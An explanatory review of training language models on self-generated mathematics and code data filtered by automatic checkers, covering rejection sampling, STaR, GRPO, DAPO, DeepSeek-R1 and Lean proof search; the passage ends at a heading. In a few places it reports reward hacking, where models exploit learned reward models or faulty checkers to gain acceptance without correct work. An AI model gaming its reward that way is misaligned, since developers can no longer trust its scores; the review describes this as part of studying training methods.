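# Checked synthetic data in mathematics and code: how it is made, what it has achieved and where it fails

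## What checkable domains offer a model that learns from its own output

Checked synthetic data is training material that a language model writes and a computer program filters. The model attempts many problems, and the program, a checker (or "verifier" in many papers), accepts or rejects each attempt. Further training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones. The method is used mainly in mathematics and programming, because a computer can often determine whether an attempt is right by comparing a final number with an answer key, running submitted code on tests, or checking a formal proof. Once the key, the tests or the formal statement exist, nobody has to grade the attempts by hand.

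Developers train on the results in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example outputs, so it uses only the accepted attempts. Reinforcement learning gives every attempt a score, called the reward, and makes the model more likely to produce attempts that score well and less likely to produce those that score badly, so the model also learns from rejected attempts. When an automatic check supplies the reward, usually 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model that writes the attempts is called the generator.

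### Why checking can be easier than solving

A sudoku solver may have to try many candidates before finding a grid that works, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses this example to illustrate problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, which occur in many fields. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a cleaner example from number theory. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but the computation can produce a certificate that a second computer verifies quickly.

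Checking an answer is not always easier than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Wei notes that some claims take far more work to check than to make. For example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but testing it would take years. Cook notes that showing a problem has no solution is typically harder than presenting one, because the searcher must know that the search was complete.

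People can also create the asymmetry by doing work in advance. A competition problem becomes trivial to check once someone has written the answer key, and a programming exercise once someone has written good tests. Much of the checkability of these fields therefore comes from earlier human work, and the supply of training problems depends on it. Formal proof needs less of this work, because a proof checker can check a proof against the statement alone, even if nobody has proved it before. Writing the statement can still take a lot of work, though. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, notes that a team of expert mathematicians on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a research project, spent a month translating the statement of a single key theorem into formal language.

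Wei draws the general rule that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task suits training if people agree on what a good solution is and a computer can check many solutions within seconds, with little noise and preferably on a graded scale. He cites as evidence the popular benchmarks of the past decade, most of which are easy to check and have now been solved. But he also notes that a benchmark without these properties would struggle to become popular, so his sample was already selected for checkability. The rule is a plausible heuristic, but nobody has measured the proportionality.

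### What the check adds to the model's own output

If a model trains on everything it writes, its training set will include its mistakes, with nothing to distinguish them from its correct answers. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that the model itself may be unable to tell them apart, using a task where every true answer can be computed. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers that ordinary software computes easily) of five-by-five matrices. They counted a prediction as right if it was within 1% of the true value. The model's single best guess was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right in only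 19.2%.

The team then trained new models from scratch on the generator's predictions for fresh matrices. A model trained on ten million unchecked predictions, fifty times the size of the original training set, was worse than its generator, an outcome known as model collapse. When a perfect checker kept only the predictions within 1% of the truth, accuracy nearly doubled. By the team's figures, the new model matched its generator even when the checker let through roughly half of the wrong predictions. The checker had access to the true eigenvalues, so each acceptance or rejection added a little outside information to the training set.

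Suppose a generator gets a problem right in 20 of 100 attempts, and the checker accepts 18 of those 20 but also 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The 8 wrong attempts it accepts are false positives, and the 2 correct attempts it rejects are false negatives. Of the 26 accepted attempts, 18 are right, so filtering raises the share of correct attempts from 20% to 69%. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference, here 49 percentage points, the generation-verification gap. It is the expected score of the generator's output after the checker has filtered or reweighted it, minus the expected score before. Retraining on the filtered set can pass this gain on to the model, minus whatever is lost because the model imitates the set imperfectly. The gap vanishes if all attempts are equally good or bad, because there is nothing to select, or if the checker's verdicts are unrelated to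 correctness, because the selection then doesn't favour correct attempts.

The gain also depends heavily on how hard the problem is. If only 10 of 1,000 attempts are right, the same checker, at the same error rates, keeps 9 correct attempts and 99 wrong ones, so about 8% of the filtered set is correct. A model has most to learn from rare successes on hard problems, and separating these from wrong attempts requires a checker with very few false positives.

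Song and colleagues tested whether a model can check its own answers. They drew 128 answers to each question in two sets of mathematics questions and had the same model grade every one. For the smallest models, and for the larger but older Llama-2 7B, using these grades brought no improvement or made the results worse under nearly every method of grading, although these models did answer some of the questions correctly. Bigger models could improve their output by grading it, and the gain, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with the computing power used in their initial training. But when the researchers repeated the cycle, the gain fell to zero within a few rounds. A simpler self-check picks the most common answer among several attempts. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test sets this majority answer was right more often than a single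 attempt, which makes it usable as a training signal.

A model that is good at producing answers may still be bad at selecting them. In a second experiment, on news summaries, Feng and colleagues used Llama-3 to select among summaries written by Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but its selections were about as useful for training as a random choice. Mathematics and code can avoid this problem because an answer key or a test suite does not depend on any model's judgment.

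### Answer keys and tests

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts checkers by what they compare an attempt with. Answer checkers compare it with a reference answer. Execution-based checkers run it, and the survey includes both program tests and formal proofs in this class. Model-based checkers are language models that judge the attempt.

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. Suppose the question is how likely two fair dice are to give an odd total, and the key holds 1/2. A checker that compares characters rejects "0.5", a false negative, while one that converts both answers to numbers accepts it. Both would also accept a response arguing that the total must be either odd or even, so the chance is 1/2. That argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would give a 1/2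 chance of rolling a twelve, but the checkers test only the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this counts as a false positive only if the designer wanted to reward valid reasoning, not just a right answer.

For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Here is an attempt at a function that recognizes leap years:

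```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The function returns the right value for 2023, 2024 and 2000, so it passes a suite made of those three tests. But it is wrong for 1900, which is divisible by four but was not a leap year. Passing means only that the program behaved correctly on the inputs in the suite. A test for 1900 would have caught this error, but as Tan observes, testing can only sample the possible inputs, whereas a formal proof covers all of them.

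### Proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. The following is a complete theorem with its proof.

```lean
theorem even_multiple (m n : ℕ) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the statement that for any natural numbers m and n, if n is even, then m × n is even. The four indented lines are the proof. The first uses the assumption that n is even to obtain a number k with n = k + k. The second supplies m × k as the candidate for half of m × n. The third replaces n with k + k, and the fourth, `ring`, confirms by algebra that m(k + k) equals mk + mk.

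Each of these four lines is a tactic, which the textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, from Lean's developers, explains as an instruction for building a proof. The tactics produce a proof term, a fully explicit formal object, which the kernel then accepts or rejects. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel is a minimal program that only checks proof terms. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to produce a proof, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. This is convenient for training a model to write proofs, because the model can guess freely and use any trick or automation, and its proofs are still checked by a small piece of code that never changes during training.

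The word `Even` and the tactics `use` and `ring` come from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users have built and reviewed. *Introduction to Lean*, a set of university lecture notes, puts Mathlib's size in 2026 at about 283,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page gives a lower count of about 221,000 theorems and lists 588 contributors. A proof can cite anything in the library, so its author rarely has to start from nothing.

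When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in use. This does not establish that the statement matches what its author had in mind, a distinction the manual's chapter on Lean proof validation makes explicit. Someone who wants to show that the product of two even numbers is a multiple of four might mistakenly write `Even (m * n)` as the conclusion and get a valid proof of the weaker claim. Lean's own home page has a harmless mismatch between a comment and a definition. The comment describes a prime as a number larger than 1 "with no trivial divisors", but every number has trivial divisors, namely 1 and itself. The formal definition below it correctly rules out divisors strictly between 1 and the number. The theorems on the page are sound because the kernel ignores comments, but it would also have accepted the definition if the mistake had been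 there instead.

### Pass rates and benchmarks

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at one problem that are correct. It depends on both the model and the problem. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that the same problem can be too hard for one model, useful for a second and already mastered by a third. The checker has no correct attempts to accept when the pass rate is zero and no incorrect ones to filter out when it is 100%.

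A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If attempts are independent, a problem with pass rate p has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%. To estimate pass@k in practice, evaluators draw n > k attempts per problem, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average over the problems in the benchmark.

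Models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem half of the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. A high pass@k, such as the 60.4% in the eigenvalue experiment, means that there are correct attempts for a good checker to find.

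A few benchmarks recur throughout the research on checked data. Some require a final answer, some a formal proof and some working code.

| Benchmark | Problems | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,500 problems from US high-school competitions, of which 5,000 form the test set; many papers use a 500-problem subset, MATH-500 | The final answer matches the key |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest with 15 questions per paper | The answer, a whole number from 0 to 999, matches the key |
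| miniF2F | 488 formal statements, mostly of high-school and olympiad problems, half for development and half for testing | The proof assistant accepts a proof |
| PutnamBench | More than 600 formal statements of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates | The proof assistant accepts a proof |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description | The function passes its unit tests |
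| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so that evaluators can use only those newer than a model's training data | The program passes the tests |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which human reviewers screened for solvability | The model's change to the code passes the project's tests for that issue |

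## How the basic loop works: sample, check, keep, retrain

The simplest way to train on checked data is a loop that needs a language model, a set of problems and a checker. Each round has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The generator writes several attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. **Check.** The checker accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. **Keep.** The developers keep the accepted attempts, often after removing near-duplicates and capping how many any one problem can contribute.
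4. **Retrain.** Supervised fine-tuning on the kept attempts produces a new model, which can serve as the generator for the next round.

Researchers call the first three steps "rejection sampling" and the repeated loop "expert iteration". The published versions differ mainly in how many attempts they sample, which model they retrain, and what they do about problems the model never solves.

### STaR and the use of hints

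Models answer many questions better if they write out their reasoning first, but collecting worked reasoning from people is expensive. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) needed only about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers. It put the examples in the prompt of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and had the model write reasoning and an answer once for each question. It kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned GPT-J on it, and used the fine-tuned model to generate reasoning in the next round. To limit overfitting, each round fine-tuned the original GPT-J rather than the latest version.

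In this loop, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong, so progress stalls once it stops solving new ones. To fix this, the team shows the model the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, a step they call rationalization. If the reasoning ends in that answer, they add it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after fine-tuning to answer directly, 68.8% with the loop and 72.5% with the loop and hints. A fine-tuned GPT-3, thirty times larger, scored 73.0%. Hints also sped up learning to add. With them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. They made little difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where the loop scored 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them, compared with 5.8% for direct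 answers.

The method needs a model that already does better than chance, and the older GPT-2 could not get started even on arithmetic. It also lets in bad reasoning when guessing is easy, since a random choice among five options is right a fifth of the time. Hints can make this worse, because a model that knows the answer can reach it without a valid argument. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried rationalization but did without it after seeing a substantial increase in such false positives.

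Others have changed the hint to make copying harder. *OpenMathInstruct-1* (Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues) showed the model a reference solution with the computed numbers replaced by letters ("7 + 2 = M books"), which reveals the plan but not the result. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave the model its own failed attempt and the right answer, and asked for a correction. It then deleted the final answer from the correction and kept the correction only if the model could recover the answer from the remaining reasoning. Training Llama-3.1-8B to prefer these corrections to the failed attempts gave an average of 22.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 20.7% for a method that picked from 16 attempts per problem and took five times as long. But picking from only two attempts gave 21.7%, so the corrections added little in this test.

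### More attempts per problem

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped the hints and the repetition. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then had each model write 100 attempts at every training question. They discarded attempts with a wrong answer or a miscalculation, and kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the kept attempts together. They named the method rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

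| Model | GSM8K accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy with filtered attempts added | Correct attempts per question, of 100 | Distinct correct attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The largest model produced the most correct attempts, but training on them did not improve it. It had overfitted the training questions and kept solving them in the same few ways. Variety seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts, because training on every correct attempt was no better than training on them with duplicates removed. The 7B model reached 49.3% when trained on distinct attempts pooled from several models.

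In the same year, Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which others have described as successful in machine translation. ReST scores outputs on a graded scale and fine-tunes several times on each batch of samples while raising the minimum score for keeping an output. Raising the threshold has no effect when the check gives only 0 or 1, so Singh and colleagues simplified the method to one round of fine-tuning per batch. They also left out human-written solutions and, as in STaR, restarted from the base model in every round. They called the result ReST-EM, a name explained in the derivation below.

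They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models with 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS, a collection with test cases. The models wrote 32 attempts at each MATH problem and 64 at each APPS problem, and the team kept at most ten per problem. Test accuracy rose by about 6 points on both benchmarks, slightly more for larger models. On MATH, the largest model reached 41.9% after three rounds. A single round with three times as many attempts reached 40.3%, so sampling again from the improved model helped a little. On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so the researchers suspected overfitting to a small problem set.

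Two of their comparisons may help explain why the loop works. For about 5,000 MATH questions, they had both a human solution and a correct one written by the model. Training on one model-written solution per question gave better results than training on one human-written solution, possibly because the model-written solutions are closer to what the model would naturally write. Restarting from the base model, rather than continuing from the last round, made no difference on APPS but gave clearly better results on HumanEval, which the training had not targeted.

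### What filtering does to the distribution

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the generator writes attempt y for problem x, and let V(x,y) be 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The kept attempts then follow the distribution

q(y|x) = p(y|x) V(x,y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(y|x) V(x,y), summed over all possible attempts y.

Z is the pass rate, the probability that the checker accepts an attempt. Filtering sets the probability of every rejected attempt to zero and divides that of every accepted attempt by Z, so the odds between any two accepted attempts stay the same. If the model writes one kind of solution ten times as often as another and both pass, the kept data has the same ten-to-one ratio. That is why Yuan and colleagues had to remove duplicates to get a varied set.

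The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from p. It is the average of log(q/p) over attempts drawn from q. For every kept attempt q/p equals 1/Z, so the divergence is exactly −log Z. A pass rate of 50% gives one bit and a pass rate of 2% gives 5.6 bits. Any other distribution r that contains only accepted attempts is further from p, because its divergence from p is −log Z plus its divergence from q. Filtering is therefore the smallest change that makes every attempt pass, though it is still a large change on hard problems. Rao and colleagues derive a similar bound, which grows with log N, for problems that the model solves once in N attempts. They argue that learning from such rare successes can destabilize training.

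Retraining fits a new model p′ to the kept attempts by raising the average of log p′(y|x) over q. To see what happens to the new pass rate Z′, write it as the average over q of p′/q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which gives

log Z′ ≥ Σ q(y|x) log p′(y|x) − Σ q(y|x) log q(y|x).

If p′ is the old model, the right-hand side equals log Z, since p/q is Z for every kept attempt. Fine-tuning raises the first sum and does not change the second. So log Z′ is at least as large as log Z, and the pass rate cannot fall.

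This is an instance of expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes q for the current model, here by sampling and filtering. The maximization step fits the model to q, here by fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues derive their loop this way, as a method for maximizing the logarithm of the chance of passing. With many problems, the guarantee covers the average of log Z over the training set if every problem counts equally. It holds only if there are enough samples to represent q and fine-tuning improves the fit. It does not cover problems outside the training set, so it is compatible with the drop on APPS. Because V is the checker's verdict, the loop raises the chance of acceptance, which includes false positives (see "What happens to a model trained against a faulty checker").

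### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward. With a 0/1 reward this is Z itself, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

∇Z = the average over p of V(x,y) ∇log p(y|x).

A developer estimates this by sampling attempts from the current model, ignoring the rejected ones and raising the log-probability of the rest. The first gradient step of fine-tuning on freshly accepted attempts does the same thing. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this link for STaR, where filtering out an attempt has the same effect as giving it zero reward. The two methods differ after that step, because the model has changed while the fine-tuning data still comes from its earlier version.

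*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on accepted attempts by its initial version with training it on accepted attempts by its current version. The two runs performed about equally early on, when the versions hardly differed, but sampling from the current version was clearly better later.

The same paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the starting point for much later work on RLVR. GRPO draws a group of G attempts at one problem, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and gives each attempt an advantage:

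Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the model, and a penalty usually keeps it close to a reference version. The older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the generator, to predict the expected reward. GRPO avoids training this network by using the group's average reward instead.

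If a share s of the group passes a 0/1 check, the advantage is √((1 − s)/s) for each accepted attempt and −√(s/(1 − s)) for each rejected one. In a group of 16, 2 passes give advantages of +2.65 and −0.38, while 14 passes give +0.38 and −2.65. Training therefore moves the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure.

Subtracting the mean does not change the expected direction of the gradient for a given problem, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own samples. The negative examples reduce noise. Filtering reinforces every detail of the accepted attempts, including details unrelated to success. GRPO counteracts this when failed attempts share those details. The difference is greatest on problems that the model mostly solves. When 14 of 16 attempts pass, filtering trains the model on 14 solutions it would probably have written anyway, whereas GRPO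 puts as much total weight on the two failures as on the 14 successes.

In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO beat fine-tuning on accepted attempts, even when both sampled from the current model. But GRPO received graded scores from a learned reward model, while the filter for fine-tuning only checked whether each answer was right or wrong. The result therefore does not isolate the effect of learning from incorrect attempts.

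### Why easy problems take over, and what developers do about it

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 2% on one problem and 80% on another, and writes 64 attempts at each. The chance of solving the hard problem at least once is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. On average, the model produces 1.3 correct attempts at the hard problem and 51 at the easy one. If every correct attempt is kept, the dataset will have about 40 times as many solutions to the easy problem, even though the model has less to learn from them. Keeping at most ten per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, cuts the ratio to about eight.

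The number of correct solutions kept per problem also determines what the training maximizes. Keeping all of them corresponds to following the gradient of Z, the problem's pass rate. Keeping an equal number for each problem corresponds to following the gradient of log Z, which is ∇Z divided by Z, so a problem with a 2% pass rate gets 50 times as much weight as it would if all were kept. GRPO falls in between, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which at the same pass rate multiplies the weight by about seven when groups are large.

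*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in MetaMathQA, a popular dataset made by rejection sampling. The dataset had no new solutions for 51.1% of the hardest problems in the MATH training set. Problems of that level were the largest group in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the new solutions. The paper tested two remedies. One kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions, which takes about 2,000 attempts at a pass rate of 2%. The other made the number of solutions proportional to the share of failed attempts, up to 192 for the hardest problems. Both capped the number of attempts, since some problems would otherwise never reach their target. The paper compared both remedies with plain rejection sampling, using the same generator (DeepSeekMath-7B-RL) and about 590,000 examples in each case.

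| Model trained on the data | MATH accuracy, plain rejection sampling | Equal number per problem | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38.7% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.7% | 45.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 53.0% | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 54.9% | 56.1% |

The two weaker models gained almost 7 points from the emphasis on hard problems. On GSM8K, where most problems are easy, the same data made all four models slightly worse. Tong and colleagues think the stronger models had already learned most of what these training problems could teach, so they needed new problems more than new solutions. One solution per hard problem does not seem to be enough, since ensuring that every hard problem had at least one in the plain dataset did little to improve accuracy on MATH. Making the full datasets took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing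 on one A100 graphics processor, though developers can reuse them for any number of models.

Solutions accepted only after many attempts are also more likely to be false positives. Rao and colleagues had people recheck accepted responses and found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, compared with 49% when it had needed five to eight.

In GRPO, a group of attempts contributes no gradient if all of them pass or all fail, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. With 16 attempts per group, this happens 72% of the time at a pass rate of 2% and 85% of the time at a pass rate of 99%. As the model improves, more of each batch consists of problems that it always solves, and the computation spent on them is wasted.

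*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, introduced dynamic sampling, which drops from the batch any problem where all or none of the model's attempts are correct, and draws more problems until the batch is full. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, taking 16 attempts at each. Plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024. Four other changes, to the clipping rule, the averaging over tokens and the treatment of overlong answers, raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. Because the team added dynamic sampling last, the 8-point gain measures its effect on top of the other changes.

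In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, dynamic sampling with groups of eight responses improved the quantity that training optimizes but not accuracy, and it used more computation. The paper attributes this to the filter, which may remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave only inferior ones. But DAPO's published rule keeps or drops whole groups, so the two teams may have tested different methods.

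Dynamic sampling also does little for hard problems, since it throws away the 72% of groups without a success. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes adapting the number of attempts to the problem, much as DART-Math does for fine-tuning data. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but increases the advantage of correct answers on problems where they are rare. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to filter partial solutions, has the model write new endings for the promising ones and trains on those endings with GRPO. This did better than plain GRPO or DAPO on several coding benchmarks.

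### How current pipelines combine the two

Reinforcement learning now does much of what STaR and ReST-EM did, but larger pipelines still use rejection sampling as one stage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such pipeline. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and code, using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then sampled from these experts, filtered the results and fine-tuned the final model on what remained.

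The best-documented case is DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes a simpler model, R1-Zero, which the company trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base with GRPO alone. Each step used 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The reward came from rules that checked the answer and the format, because DeepSeek had found that learned reward models invite reward hacking in long training runs. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

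1. Supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. Rejection sampling from the resulting model, followed by supervised fine-tuning on the accepted attempts and on other material such as writing tasks.
4. More reinforcement learning, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

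*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the third stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, and that fine-tuning started afresh from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from the model that had written the examples. The reinforcement learning of the first two stages therefore reached the final model only through the text it produced, which DeepSeek could filter and combine with data for general skills. The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned preference rewards only in the last 400 because using them for longer risked reward hacking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's account the clearest documentation of such a recipe and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models follow the same recipe.

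*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) applies the loop outside mathematics and code, to a model that reasons about images for agents in the physical world. Its developers consider reinforcement learning good at sharpening reasoning but too inefficient for producing it in bulk. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, they had the model write four attempts at each question from a large pool. A language model graded the reasoning for coherence, repetition and grounding in the image, and the developers favored questions on which the surviving attempts agreed. They then retrained from the original pretrained checkpoint on this data and used the result as the starting point for a second stage of reinforcement learning.

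## Searching for proofs in Lean

In the basic loop, the generator writes a complete attempt and the checker checks it once, at the end. Lean can also check each step of a proof as soon as the generator proposes it. A prover (a model plus a search program) can then drop an illegal step and try another. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Writing the whole proof in one go would succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If Lean rejected every wrong step immediately, about 20 proposed steps would be enough. The real saving is smaller, because a legal step may not lead to a proof. The model has to learn which legal steps are worth following, and the searches supply the training data.

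### One proof as a search

Lean represents an unfinished proof as a list of goals, statements still to be proved, each with its own assumptions. A tactic replaces a goal with zero or more new goals, and proving all of these proves the original. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that, for natural numbers, if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The assumption n ≤ m is named `h₀`, and the tactics are written in Lean 3, the version then in use.

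| Step | Goal | Tactic | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + k ≤ m + k | `induction k` | n + 0 ≤ m + 0; and n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), assuming n + k ≤ m + k |
| 2 | n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact h₀` | None |
| 3 | n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) | `rw nat.succ_le_succ_iff` | n + k ≤ m + k |
| 4 | n + k ≤ m + k | `exact k_ih` | None |

The first tactic starts a proof by induction on k. The base case is `h₀`, since adding 0 changes nothing. The third tactic cancels 1 from both sides of the inductive step, which leaves a goal identical to the induction hypothesis, `k_ih`. No goals remain after step 4, so the proof is complete.

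A prover finds these four tactics among many others. At the first goal, the model might instead propose going through an intermediate number, since a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c. If it picks 0, the new goals are n + k ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ m + k. Lean accepts this step because proving both goals would prove the theorem. The second goal is easy to prove, but the first is false unless n and k are both 0, so further search can't complete this branch. A prover needs only one working tactic for each goal, but it has to prove every new goal that the tactic creates.

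### GPT-f and expert iteration

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes GPT-f, an OpenAI system that searched for proofs in Metamath, which is simpler than Lean and has substitution as its only rule. Even in Metamath, the prover can choose from unlimited possible steps, because a step can contain any mathematical expression. To prove 3 + 2 = 5 through an intermediate term, for example, it has to come up with 4 + 1. A language model can write such expressions, which a mechanical procedure would struggle to find.

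GPT-f keeps a queue of open goals and takes the one whose chain of tactics has the highest probability under the model. It samples 32 tactics for that goal, discards the illegal ones, adds the new goals to the queue and repeats this up to 128 times. After a round of searches, the team trained the model to predict the tactics in the proofs it had found. They also trained it to predict whether the search had proved each goal it visited. In the example above, 0 ≤ m + k would count as proved and n + k ≤ 0 as unproved. The search then used this second prediction, called a value function, to choose which goals to explore first.

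Two rounds raised the share of validation theorems that the 700-million-parameter model proved from 42.6% to 47.2%. Without the value function, the share rose only to 43.2%. Most of this model's gain therefore came from learning where to search, which required the failed branches. A 160-million-parameter model gained more from the proofs themselves, rising from 34.8% to 38.3% without the value function and to 40.7% with it.

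Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, moved the method to Lean and replaced the yes-or-no prediction with an estimate of how long a goal's proof would be. They assigned an infinite proof length to goals that the search had visited but not proved, although some may have been provable. They discarded searches that found no proof, since these contain only negative examples. As in STaR, every round of fine-tuning restarted from the same base model.

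Over eight rounds, pass@1 on held-out Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. By then the model's own searches supplied over 90% of the training data. Human proofs already existed for every training theorem, so the model was learning from new proofs of known results. The average length of its proofs fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0. Using the same computation for more searches with the original model helped less.

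The difference is clearer in a test on 5,600 artificial inequalities. At the highest of seven difficulty levels, repeated search without retraining proved none of the 800 statements, while expert iteration proved six, although the team had supplied no proofs at that level. On miniF2F, the test score with 64 attempts per problem rose only from 33.6% to 36.6%, using the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on one A100. The team had written 327 formal statements by hand as practice for this benchmark, but expert iteration proved only 100 of them. They suspected that the collection had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

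### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues at Meta adapted Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in strong Go and chess programs. Their prover repeatedly selects a partial proof of the whole theorem, extends all its open goals and updates its estimates of which tactics work. A critic, their version of the value function, estimates the chance of proving each goal, and a tactic's value is the product of the estimates for the goals it creates. If a tactic creates two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, its value is 0.09, so one goal that is unlikely to be proved is enough to give the tactic a low value.

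The team also compared training on the shortest proof of each theorem with training on all the proofs found in the search. On Metamath's validation theorems, the shortest proofs gave a pass@8 of 68.6%, and all the proofs gave 57.4%. On a set of identities such as the triple-angle formula for cosh, the prover solved 71.3% with the shortest proofs and 37.5% with all of them. All these proofs are valid, so correctness alone does not make a proof good training material, probably because longer proofs teach the model to take unnecessary steps.

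Each goal that a search closes is also a small theorem with a proof, even if the final proof does not use it. Adding the shortest proofs of all such goals raised the score on the identities to 78.1%. On Metamath, it lowered the validation score to 65.0% but slightly raised the test score.

The prover solved 41.0% of the miniF2F test set with 64 attempts per problem. It had been trained on the statements in the validation half of the benchmark, without their proofs. Training took about 1,360 A100-days.

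### Whole proofs and repair

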